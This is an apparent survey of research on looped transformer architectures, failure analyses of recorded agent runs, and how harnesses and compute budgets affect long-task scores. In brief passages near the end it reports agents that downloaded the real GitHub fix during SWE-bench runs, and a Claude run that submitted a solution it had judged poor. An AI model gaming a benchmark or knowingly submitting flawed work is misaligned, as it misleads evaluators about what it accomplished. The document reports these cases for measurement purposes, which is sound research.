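Researchers can test whether looping itself helps by comparing a looped model with an ordinary one that applies the same number of layers. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with models of up to a billion parameters, all trained on 250 billion tokens of the same data. In the table, perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other columns give average accuracy in percent. "Reasoning primitives" are small puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, what is d?"

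| Model | Layers applied | Perplexity | Facts from memory | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 12 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 24 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, looped six times | 24 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 24 separate layers | 24 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 24 separate layers, trained to be alike | 24 | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

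A 12-layer model looped twice did better on mathematics and reasoning than a model with 24 separate layers, despite having half as many layer parameters. It was worse at predicting text and recalling facts. Even a four-layer model looped six times did better than the 24-layer model on the reasoning primitives.

A model with 24 separate layers could copy the looped one exactly by using the same parameters in both halves, so looping changed the solution that training found rather than adding an ability that separate layers lack. If a task repeats one operation, a looped model has to learn it only once, while an ordinary model may have to learn it separately at several depths.

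The last row of the table supports this explanation. Saunshi and colleagues trained an ordinary 24-layer model with an extra penalty that made each block of four layers resemble the next. It kept its ability to predict text and did as well as the looped models, or better, on reasoning. The parameters of successive blocks ended up almost identical, so one could call it a looped model in all but name. Still, a developer could make this change purely in training, without adding a loop to the network. (A weaker penalty lowered the reasoning score to 42.5%, below the ordinary model's, so the effect isn't simple.)

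Zhu and colleagues found a larger gap on an artificial task. Their small models had to evaluate nested expressions such as (*a* × *b*) + (*c* − *d*), with up to 24 operations, and give the remainder after division by 23 without writing any steps. A model with three layers looped four times got 92.2% right, compared with 34.8% for one with 12 separate layers and 11.0% for one with three layers and no loops.

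The 12-layer model could in principle have copied the looped one, so its low score was also a failure to learn. The 12-layer model scored 94.4% on expressions of up to 16 operations. The gap may also depend on how the layers are divided, because six layers looped twice scored only 35.1%, almost the same as the ordinary model. Zhu and colleagues report the best of three training runs for each design, which makes it hard to tell how reliable any of the designs was.

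Another experiment explains why looped models do relatively poorly on facts. Zhu and colleagues trained small models to memorise invented biographies and measured how much information they stored. Models with and without loops both stored about 2 bits per parameter. Looping can help a model combine the knowledge it has stored, but it doesn't let the model store more.

### Better use of computation or simply more of it

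Looping looks worse when computation is the limit and the measure is how well a model predicts text. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained models with one, two, four or eight loops and estimated how many ordinary parameters the loops were worth:

effective parameters = parameters outside the block + *r*^0.46 × parameters in the block

Here *r* is the number of loops. With an exponent of 1, a repeated block would be as good as a new one, and with an exponent of 0, repeating it would add nothing. At 0.46, running a block four times is worth about 1.9 separate blocks.

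A looped model might have 220 million parameters outside the looped block and 190 million inside it, a split that fits the researchers' example. With four loops, it performs like an ordinary model with 220 + 1.9 × 190, or about 580 million parameters. But training it takes as much compute as training an ordinary model with 220 + 4 × 190, or almost a billion. A developer with enough memory would do better to train the billion-parameter model.

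*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) similarly finds that separate layers generally give better results when training computation is the limit and there is room for more parameters, although models with two loops come close. *LoopMTP* (2026) reports that a model with three to nine loops needs about 2.5 to 7 times as much computation as a model of the same size with no loops.

These results do not show how much looping helps on long tasks, because they measure text prediction, which looped models are relatively bad at. In the table above, the 12-layer model that was looped twice predicted text worse than the 24-layer model but solved more mathematics problems. Looping could therefore help more on problems with several dependent steps than the exponent of 0.46 suggests.

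Looping looks better when the number of parameters is fixed. Prairie and colleagues fixed the amount of training computation and varied how much of it went to more loops and how much to more data. At the smallest budget for the 140-million-parameter models, looping lowered the Core score slightly, from 7.9 to 7.6. At the largest budget, it raised their score from 15.0 to 16.2 and that of the 370-million-parameter models from 18.1 to 20.1. According to the fitted curves, the best way to use ten times as much computation is with about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as much data. The comparison did not include using the extra computation to train a larger model.

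Loops may also help when data is scarce. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a looped model with 97 million parameters scored 76.2% on BLiMP, a grammar test, while an ordinary 48-layer model that used the same computation scored 70.8%. The researchers had registered this comparison before seeing the final results from the deeper models. But the ordinary models scored worse as they got deeper, even though they fitted their training data better, and the shallowest scored 75.2%. The looped model therefore beat the shallowest model by only about one point, and most of its 5.4-point lead over the 48-layer model came from avoiding the harm that the extra layers did.

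A looped model can also save computation by using fewer loops on easy tokens. In Ouro, a small component called an exit gate estimates after each loop whether another would help. The smaller Ouro model scored about 66% on MMLU with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67.4% when it always ran four.

Geiping's model can also stop early, when two successive loops give nearly the same prediction. On average it ran 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. But Ouro's accuracy on moral scenarios rose only from 24% with one loop to 26% with four. These are different models, but the contrast is a reason not to treat the number of loops a model uses as a measure of how much useful reasoning it does.

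Researchers disagree partly because they hold different things equal when they compare models. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, warns that two models can take the same computation to run but different amounts to train. Geiping's model, for example, takes as much computation to run with 32 loops as a 50-billion-parameter model, but training it took about as much as training a 32-billion-parameter model. One reason is that the training algorithm worked backwards through only the last eight loops.

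It is hard to match a looped model to an ordinary one in computation, parameter count and attention cache size all at once. In an example from *SMELT* (2026), a looped model runs the middle six of its 12 layers twice, so it applies 18 layers. To keep its computation per token equal to that of an ordinary 12-layer model, the designer has to make it narrower or remove layers. That also reduces the number of parameters and the size of the attention cache, so the designer must make up for both elsewhere, and the two models end up differing in several ways besides the loop.

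### Loops together with written reasoning

Since loops and written reasoning can partly replace each other, one might expect a model to need only one of them. The models tested so far did better with both. The reasoning versions of Ouro write out their work and run four loops for every token. When Zhu and colleagues changed the number of loops, scores on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems in mathematics and science, changed as follows:

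| Loops | Ouro 1.4B, % correct | Ouro 2.6B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 (as in training) | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 8 | 66.8 | 39.3 |

With one loop, the smaller model failed almost completely, even though it could still write a long solution. On MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, the base version of the same model fell less far, from 67% to 41%. (Guessing would give 25%.)

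The compounding formula may explain the contrast, since a long solution has more tokens that can go wrong. In that case, the loops help with long answers by making each step more reliable, and the plain account and the architecture account would both be correct. But the base and reasoning versions were trained differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Running more loops than in training made performance worse, especially for the larger model. In Parcae, the benefit of extra loops levelled off near the number used in training. A developer can't get a longer chain of reliable reasoning just by running a finished model for more loops.

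Written reasoning helped Geiping's model even at 32 loops. Without a system prompt, the model solved 28.1% of GSM8K problems, and 32.6% when the prompt included eight examples with written reasoning. The examples may also have helped in other ways.

None of these tests holds total computation fixed, so they don't show whether more loops or more tokens would help more for the same computation. By the formula above, Geiping's model uses as much computation on one token at 32 loops as on about six tokens at four loops. A fair test would train models for each way of dividing the same computation between loops and tokens, then compare them on tasks of increasing length.

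The better choice probably depends on the task. A loop updates every position at once, and *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) builds this property into its formal comparison. Loops therefore suit calculations with many parts that a model can do at the same time. They also take up no room in the context, but an agent can't reread a result it worked out only in a loop. If it needs that result 200 actions later, it has to either write it down at the time or work it out again.

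### Continuous thoughts

Researchers often discuss Coconut alongside looped models, but it repeats a different step. Zhu and colleagues describe the model as taking the internal numbers from its last layer and feeding them back in as if they were the next token. This "continuous thought" replaces a written word, so the model can reason for several passes without turning its results into text.

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) distinguishes Coconut's approach from recurrent depth. Coconut applies a fixed number of layers at each position and gets more computation by adding positions, so its context grows as it reasons. A looped model applies more layers at the same position, so evidence that one design works is not evidence that the other does.

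The designs can also need very different numbers of steps. Zhu and colleagues consider the task of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. If the shortest route between the network's most distant connected points has 1,000 links, a model needs about 1,000 continuous thoughts but only 11 loops, because each loop can double the length of the routes found so far. These figures count sequential steps, not total work, and the looped construction uses a simplified transformer in which every position can attend to every other.

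Geiping and colleagues combined looped layers with a state carried between tokens, without extra training. Their model normally starts each token from a random working state. When it started from the previous token's final state instead, it needed one or two fewer loops on average. Ordinary transformers need special training to reuse their internal states this way.

### A memory carried along the text

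Other recurrent designs carry a memory along the text instead of repeating layers. One of them, Gated DeltaNet, adds a forgetting mechanism to the DeltaNet update described earlier. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next combines Gated DeltaNet layers with ordinary attention layers. It is the hybrid that outlasted larger attention-only models in the running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues.

The test supplied the plan, so better planning can't explain this result. A recurrent memory also seems well suited to keeping a total, because it can add each new number to what it already holds. Keeping a total is easier than following the five cups, which these layers can't do at every length.

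But nothing shows that the recurrent layers were responsible. Qwen3-Next and the larger models differ in training as well as architecture, and the comparison did not match parameters, data or computation. To test this explanation, researchers would have to train two versions of one model on the same data, one with the recurrent layers and one with attention in their place, and test both on the running sum. If the hybrid still lasted longer, they could then try tasks in which the agent has to choose its own steps.

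### Reinforcement learning and long tasks

The papers on Geiping's model, Ouro, Parcae and Saunshi's looped models report no results on long agent tasks. Their closest test to agent work is HumanEval, in which a model writes one short Python function at a time. A model can do well on it without using tools, reacting to an unexpected result or keeping a record over hundreds of actions.

Zhu and colleagues tried to improve Ouro with reinforcement learning, but the fast software that generates practice attempts requires every token to go through the same number of layers, and Ouro varies how many loops it runs. They first tried generating attempts with all four loops and training the model as if it had stopped earlier, which didn't help. When they used four loops throughout, training ran normally but the model got no better. They suspect it was too small to gain much after its extensive training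 on worked solutions.

That failure matters for long tasks because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to turn language models into agents. If GPT-6 Astra does loop its layers, as reports suggest, OpenAI has presumably found a way to train a looped agent at scale. The open experiments don't include such an agent, so they can't show how much skill it would lose without its loops.

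## Failure studies: what goes wrong in recorded agent runs

Researchers who cannot inspect a commercial model's internals can still read logs of what its agents did. A harness normally records everything the agent wrote, every command it ran and every response it got. Several groups have examined thousands of these logs to find out where long runs go wrong.

### Finding the mistake that mattered

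Most of these studies follow the same procedure:

1. Run agents on tasks with a clear test of success, and keep the full log of each run.
2. In each failed run, find the step where it went wrong.
3. Put the mistake into a category, such as a planning error or a forgotten instruction.
4. Compare how common each category is across domains, models or task lengths.

The second step is the hardest. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gives a typical definition: a step contains a decisive error if the failed run would have succeeded had that error been corrected and the rest of the run gone well. Annotators judge this from the log, so each label is partly a guess about what would have happened.

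The decisive error can also come long before the visible failure. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs and found that the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks. The decisive error had occurred by step 7 in half of the runs. Half were past recovery by about step 12, and half had shown some outward sign of trouble by about step 16.

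Language models can label logs cheaply, but they are least accurate on long runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), their accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of runs.

Studies usually report agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

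Kappa is 0.6 if two annotators agree on 80% of runs and would have agreed on 50% by chance, and 1 if they agree on every run. Zhao's annotators reached kappas between 0.78 and 0.94, but both started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have made their answers more alike.

### Making the same tasks longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, built a benchmark called HORIZON that lengthens tasks in a controlled way. They define a task's length as the smallest number of actions that could complete it. An agent that flounders for 50 steps on an easy task is therefore not doing a long one. They lengthen tasks in two ways:

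- **Depth** adds steps that the agent can't skip. An agent that only had to make a log file writable must now first make it read-only and check that this worked.
- **Breadth** joins separate tasks into one. A web agent might have to summarise a product's reviews, then find the cost of the latest cancelled order, then the cost of the latest pending one.

GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, failed in 1,995 of 3,132 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot with two arms.

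On the robot tasks, success fell much faster than the compounding formula predicts. The GPT-5 agent completed 92.6% of the shortest tasks and 7.4% of the longest. According to HORIZON's project page, these tasks combine at most five subtasks. If each subtask independently succeeded 92.6% of the time, all five would succeed 68% of the time. The subtasks are not independent, because each starts from wherever the last one left the arms and cubes. The agent also has to write its whole plan in advance, so it must predict those positions and can't correct mistakes once the arms are moving.

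An AI judge then sorted the failed runs into seven categories:

- **Environment:** something changed or failed, and the agent did not notice or adapt.
- **Instruction:** the task was unclear, or the agent understood only part of it.
- **False assumption:** the agent took something for granted without checking.
- **Planning error:** the agent chose the wrong steps or put them in the wrong order.
- **Catastrophic forgetting:** the agent stopped following a constraint that was still in its context.
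- **History error accumulation:** the agent kept building on an earlier mistake.
- **Memory limitation:** the agent lost information that no longer fitted in its context.

On a sample of 40 runs, two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.61, and the judge agreed with one human at 0.84. Planning errors were the largest category in every domain:

| Domain | Failed runs | Planning errors | Other common categories |
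|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms | 78 | 94.9% | None |
| Databases | 53 | 79.3% | False assumptions 7.5% |
| Websites | 582 | 74.9% | Environment 11.3%, memory limitation 6.2% |
| Operating systems | 1,282 | 36.7% | Instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limitation 15.1% |

These figures are approximate. The shares by domain imply that 51% of all failures were planning errors, while the paper's shares by model imply 57%.

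Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning errors and forgotten constraints come to dominate as tasks get longer. But they break down the failures by domain and by model, not by task length, so the published figures don't show such a shift. Forgotten constraints also look rare. By the paper's totals for each model, forgetting and false assumptions together account for only about 3% of failures. (One of its charts gives a larger share to the group that includes both, so the true figure may be higher.)

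*Coherence Collapse* (2026) compares failures by length, using 914 failed coding runs. "Confused thrashing", in which an agent makes one muddled attempt after another, rose from 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest. Cases in which an agent found nearly the right fix and then spoiled it stayed at 10% to 11%. As the paper points out, thrashing itself makes a run longer, so the length of the run may not be what causes the thrashing.

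Task difficulty distorts such comparisons too. Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, which makes long runs look like a cause of failure. But *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared agents on 416 coding tasks that some solved and others did not, and found that the successful agents took more steps. A shift in the mix of failures would therefore have to be measured against task length, which HORIZON controls, rather than run length.

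### What happens after the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do after they go wrong. They used 2,518 runs: 1,851 on terminal tasks, 565 on software repair and 102 on biological data analysis. Most of the runs came from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In each run, human annotators marked the first step that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. Agreement between annotators on that step had a kappa of 0.73. The resulting benchmark is called TRAVERSE.

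After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% of runs, they never acknowledged the mistake in their later reasoning. In about 84% of the failed terminal and software runs, the last step looked correct.

Recovery varied enormously by domain. Agents solved the task after a first mistake in 72% of software-repair runs but in only 19% of terminal runs, even though they noticed their mistakes more often in the terminal. Within each domain, noticing made almost no difference:

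| Domain | Recovered after noticing | Recovered without noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 76% | 76% |
| Terminal tasks | 18% | 16% |

Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to the feedback each environment gives. In software repair, tests expose bad changes and confirm good ones, whether or not the agent had doubts. In many terminal tasks, an agent can suspect that something is wrong but have no reliable way to check a fix. If this is right, an agent could get much better at long tasks just by having better tests, with no change in the model.

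They also report that the same pattern appeared under all four harnesses and that the differences between harnesses followed the tasks. The data can't fully separate the effects of harness and task, because SWE-agent and OpenHands appeared only in software repair and Terminus 2 only in terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues call the recovery results directional. Zhao and colleagues' runs are better for separating harness from task, because they put seven models through three harnesses on the same 89 tasks.

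### Do mistakes cause more mistakes?

One wrong step made another much more likely. In software repair, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

This contradicts the compounding formula's assumption that errors are independent, but it doesn't prove that one error causes the next. For example, errors could be independent within every run, with an error rate of 50% in a tenth of the runs and 1% in the rest. Across all runs, a step would then be wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 43% of the time after a wrong one, a ratio of about 12, even though no error caused another.

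Some of the effect is probably causal. Agents build on bad files and false conclusions, and Sinha and colleagues showed self-conditioning directly by planting errors. The logs alone are not enough to determine how much of the ratio comes from this and how much comes from some runs being harder than others.

To separate causes from consequences, Rahman and colleagues had AI judges mark each of 6,967 mistakes as either an originating fault or the result of an earlier one. If an agent wrongly assumes that a library is installed and then runs five commands that need it, the assumption is the originating fault and the five failed commands are consequences. The table shows the five families of mistakes that bear most on planning and state tracking:

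| Family | Share of all mistakes | Originating faults within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Action, such as invalid or repeated commands | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning and strategy | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning, such as false assumptions | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% |
| Memory and context | 1.2% | 74% |

Planning and reasoning errors account for 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while action errors account for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. A simple count of errors would therefore make agents look worse at issuing commands than they are, because many of those commands failed as a result of an earlier misjudgement.

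Rahman and colleagues go further and describe faulty actions as mainly symptoms. But faulty actions are so common that they still account for more originating faults than any other family, about 1,100, compared with about 770 for planning and 520 for reasoning.

### Why failure labels can't explain the gains

Failure studies describe the tasks that agents still get wrong, so they can miss gains on the tasks that agents now get right. Suppose an old agent fails 80 out of 100 tasks, 40 through bad planning and 40 through losing track of the state. A new one fails 20, 15 through bad planning and 5 through losing track of the state. Planning got much better, since planning failures fell from 40 to 15, even though their share of all failures rose from half to three quarters.

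Fixing one weakness can also expose another. An agent that used to fail at step 7 may now reach step 60 and fail there because of a problem that never came up in its shorter runs.

The failure categories overlap. Wang, Bai and colleagues say that one run can show several kinds of failure at once, but the judge prompt on HORIZON's project page calls for a single primary type. One of their examples of a planning error is an agent that deletes a database backup before the data has finished transferring. This was a bad plan if the agent knew that the transfer was still running, but the log would show the same deletion if the agent wrongly believed that the transfer had finished, in which case the order of steps was sensible and the error was in tracking the state.

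In the robot tasks, 94.9% of failures count as planning errors, but some of these may be state-tracking errors. In one recorded failure, the robot reaches for a second cube while its gripper still holds the first. The agent may have planned badly or failed to track that its gripper was full. Because it outputs only a plan, either mistake would appear as a faulty plan.

Rahman spreads state tracking even more widely across categories. Losing track of progress counts as a memory error, a false belief about the current state as a reasoning error, failing to check the state as a tool error, and imagining a result that never appeared as a perception error. The 1.2% for memory is therefore a poor measure of how often agents lose track of the state. Zhao and colleagues group mistakes by what triggered them and find that most decisive errors are epistemic, meaning they start with what the agent believes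 or how it uses information. Many errors that look like bad planning may start this way.

Judges can't yet apply more detailed labels consistently enough for them to help. When two AI judges sorted the same mistakes, their agreement (kappa) was 0.66 on the ten broad families, 0.64 on whether a mistake was an originating fault or a consequence, and only 0.30 on the detailed types. Rahman and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusions from any single detailed type. About 43% of their failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single first mistake, so the figures on first mistakes leave out a large share of failures.

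None of these schemes has a category for too little sequential computation. If an agent chose badly because its network had too few layers for the problem, an annotator would probably label the mistake a planning or reasoning error. Failure labels therefore provide almost no evidence for or against the architecture explanation.

### Would better base models be enough?

Wang, Bai and colleagues argue that scaling up base models is unlikely to fix these failures and that agents need better methods for planning, memory and checking their work. They see diminishing returns from a stronger model on the longest website, operating-system and database tasks, where the two models' success rates converged.

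The compounding formula alone predicts that success rates converge at low values as tasks get longer. A model with a step accuracy of 0.97 completes 54% of 20-step tasks, and one with 0.99 completes 82%, a gap of 28 points. On 300-step tasks they succeed about 0% and 5% of the time, a gap of only 5 points, although the second model's horizon is still three times as long. To see whether a stronger model helps, researchers should compare horizon lengths, since nearly every model fails if the task is long enough.

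The experiment didn't vary scale either. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet came out in the same year from different companies, and neither is a larger version of the other. Memory limitation accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's. A difference that large between two models of the same generation suggests that the mix of failures on long tasks depends heavily on the model.

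The claim has better support elsewhere, since larger models still showed self-conditioning and Qwen3's thinking mode removed it. But thinking mode is a product of training, so it is unclear whether it counts as a better model or a better method. The claim is plausible if "base model" means only size and general pretraining, but the training experiments are evidence against it if the term also includes reinforcement learning on long tasks.

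### Comparing generations with one set of categories

A more useful failure study would run successive models from one developer on the same tasks in the same harness, and have annotators label the logs without knowing which model produced them. It would report each type of failure as a rate per opportunity instead of a share of all failures. If an agent had to remember a constraint 500 times and broke it 20 times, the rate is 4%, regardless of how many other failures occurred. If that rate fell from one model to the next, it would be direct evidence that the skill had improved, though not of what caused the improvement.

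The closest published comparison is small and old. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the AI evaluation nonprofit METR sorted 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, into the same categories. Repeating a failed action accounted for more than a third of GPT-4's failures but 2 of o1's 32. Giving up too early accounted for about a quarter of GPT-4's failures and half of o1's.

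The first change is probably too large to be due to chance, and it is consistent with an agent making better use of what has just happened. The second doesn't show that o1 gave up more readily, since o1 may have been failing on harder tasks. *ProbeLLM* (2026) also traces which weaknesses disappear between model versions, but it tests models on general questions, not long agent runs.

Some newer benchmarks measure failures in a form that would suit this comparison. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) has models direct robots while the tasks change, and it reports error rates per decision. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-SOL misjudged the state of the robots' assignments in only 0.09% of decisions, compared with 2.04% for a small fine-tuned Qwen3 model. Yet after an interruption, it resumed the suspended work only 57.1% of the time, and the small model never did. An agent can evidently track assignments almost perfectly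 and still fail to return to an unfinished job.

*OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, follows each task through several stages, which helps show where one system does better than another. GPT-6 Astra consulted fewer of the available sources than a DeepSeek model (85.1% against 96.5%), but the two found the necessary information in time about equally often (77.8% against 78.1%). Astra's advantage appeared after that stage, when it went on to act in 68.6% of cases, against 57.1% for the DeepSeek model.

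Across the six systems in that test, 64.8% of failures were on tasks that the same system failed in all three attempts. Some of this is chance, because a system that fails 64% of the time, as Anthropic's Fable did, would have about 41% of its failures on such tasks even if every task were equally hard, and a weaker system would have more. Still, many of the remaining failures seem to come from tasks that a given system can't yet do, rather than from occasional slips that another attempt would avoid.

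## Comparisons with the model held fixed: agent software and computing budget

Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change its agent software or computing budget. If the same model then finishes more long tasks, the improvement cannot come from its architecture or training. The size of these gains also matters when comparing releases, because a new model often comes with new agent software and a larger computing budget.

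### Summaries and notes

A long web search fills the context with pages, most of them useless. *Lost in the Maze* (2025) introduces SLIM, a harness that periodically replaces the history with a summary and gives the model separate tools for searching and for opening pages. With o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, SLIM answered 56% of the questions correctly in BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find online. The next best open-source harness scored 8 points lower, and SLIM made a quarter to a sixth as many tool calls as competing harnesses.

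Summarising substitutes for state tracking, since the model reads a short record instead of working out the situation from a long history. But SLIM also changed the tools, so the summaries may not account for all 8 points.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiAgent*, came closer to separating planning from state tracking. Their harness works like this:

1. The model writes a subgoal.
2. It acts until it judges that it has reached the subgoal.
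3. The harness replaces those actions and their results with a summary.
4. The model can call back the full record of an earlier subgoal if it needs the details.

With GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, average success on five kinds of task rose from 21% to 42%. The gain was very uneven. Success went from 10% to 60% on Tyreworld, where the agent changes a car tyre, and stayed at 50% on Gripper, where it moves objects between rooms. Hu and colleagues also tested parts of the harness separately on Tyreworld:

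| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full history, no subgoals | 10% |
| Subgoals, full history kept | 40% |
| Subgoals, old steps hidden, only the last result of each kept | 30% |
| Subgoals and summaries, no way to call back details | 50% |
| Complete harness | 60% |

Writing subgoals, which is planning, added 30 of the 50 points, and managing the record added the other 20. But the harness needs the subgoals to decide what to summarise, so memory management was not tested alone. Hiding old steps without a proper summary was worse than keeping everything, which suggests that a short context helps only if it still contains the right facts. All of these rates are multiples of ten, so there may have been only about ten tasks, and a 10-point difference could be a single task.

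An agent can also keep notes in files and read them later. Notes substitute for state tracking, and a to-do list partly substitutes for planning as well. But notes go out of date. Chen and colleagues cite a test of memory in which seven systems averaged 27.9%, and performance got worse as later text revised the facts. Summaries may also drop an instruction that hasn't mattered yet, such as a safety rule.

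### Separating the planner from the executor

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. The first harness was a plain loop of reasoning and acting, usually called ReAct. In the second, the model wrote a full plan without using tools, and a fresh call to the same model carried it out. The third split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The second and third harnesses make the model plan at a set time, but the quality of the plan still depends on the model.

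On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These scores exclude runs spoiled by a software fault, which mostly affected the two harnesses with planners. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. The plain loop also had different web tools, so planning may not account for the whole gap.

The two harnesses with planners had the same tools, which makes them easier to compare. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% when it simply carried out its plan and 75.2% with the rater, so more structure isn't always better. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% on the easier questions when it had to plan first, about 23 points below its score with its best harness.

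Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off. The planning stage may therefore have supplied thinking that Opus would normally do by itself.

An early plan can also be hard to abandon. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, noticed only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

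### Checking results

Checking repairs mistakes in planning and state tracking after they happen, but it doesn't replace either one. Suppose a model has a step accuracy of 0.99, and a check fixes 80% of its errors without spoiling any correct steps. The effective accuracy is then 0.998, and by the compounding formula the horizon rises from 69 steps to 346.

Checks help most when they bring in outside information. Chen and colleagues survey research finding that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without such information, and that trying can make it worse. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares 66 pairings of models and harnesses, reports that models start almost all repairs themselves. The outcome often depends on whether the harness returns a failure as feedback the model can use.

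### Choosing among several attempts

A harness can also run the whole task several times and submit one of the attempts. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to judge whether each step of a run is correct. To choose among finished runs, Scout gives each one a probability of being correct, and the harness submits the run with the highest. Rahman and colleagues compared it with much larger models choosing from the same runs, on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software):

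| Who chooses | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (one attempt by Claude Opus 4.6) | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so Scout's gain there is seven or eight tasks. On SWE-bench, a single attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.8%, only 1.2 points behind Scout and the best of any single agent in the comparison. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal tasks, which probably explains some of the difference. On BixBench, a test of biological data analysis that Scout's training did not cover, choosing among 16 attempts raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

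Selecting among several attempts doesn't change the agent's planning or state tracking. It can't help with a task on which every attempt fails, and five attempts use about five times as much computing as one. It also requires restarting from the same point, which may be impossible after the agent has sent an email or deleted a file.

### More computation for the same model

Budget alone can change a score by more than most harness changes do. *Lost in the Maze* reports results for o3 in SLIM under different limits on how long the agent could search:

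| Search limit | BrowseComp | GAIA | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.0% | 53.4% | 42.4% |
| 25 | 33.0% | 67.0% | 41.3% |
| 50 | 44.7% | 69.9% | 38.5% |
| 100 | 53.7% | 74.8% | 42.0% |
| 150 | 56.0% | 77.7% | 42.5% |

On BrowseComp, the same model in the same harness gained 34 points with a higher limit. Raising the limit made no clear difference on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, where the agent averaged fewer than two searches at every limit.

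A larger budget also does little for an agent that already has enough. METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and its measured time horizon barely changed. So a comparison between two models can mislead if the budget cuts one off early but is more than the other needs.

### Complete harnesses compared

Commercial harnesses combine many of these mechanisms, and their makers tune them for particular models. METR tested whether commercial harnesses beat its own simpler ones at long tasks, comparing Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. Triframe calls the model to suggest and rate several possible actions before each move.

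Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results, which is nearly an even split. Codex came out ahead in only 14.5%, though that difference wasn't statistically significant either. The test may be slightly unfair to the commercial products, which are designed to work with a user present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, when there was no user to reply.

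A difference between harnesses means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs with the same setup. Liu and Han (2026) measured both in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with one command-line tool and no way to shorten the context. On the 45 hardest tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness changed the same share.

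On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models. There were bigger gaps for particular pairings. Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode did not continue answers that hit the output limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. (Network access mattered more than either. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen agents downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han threw those runs out.)

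Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, found larger differences on 274 office and software tasks. They ran ten models in seven harnesses, and for nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. They ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise.

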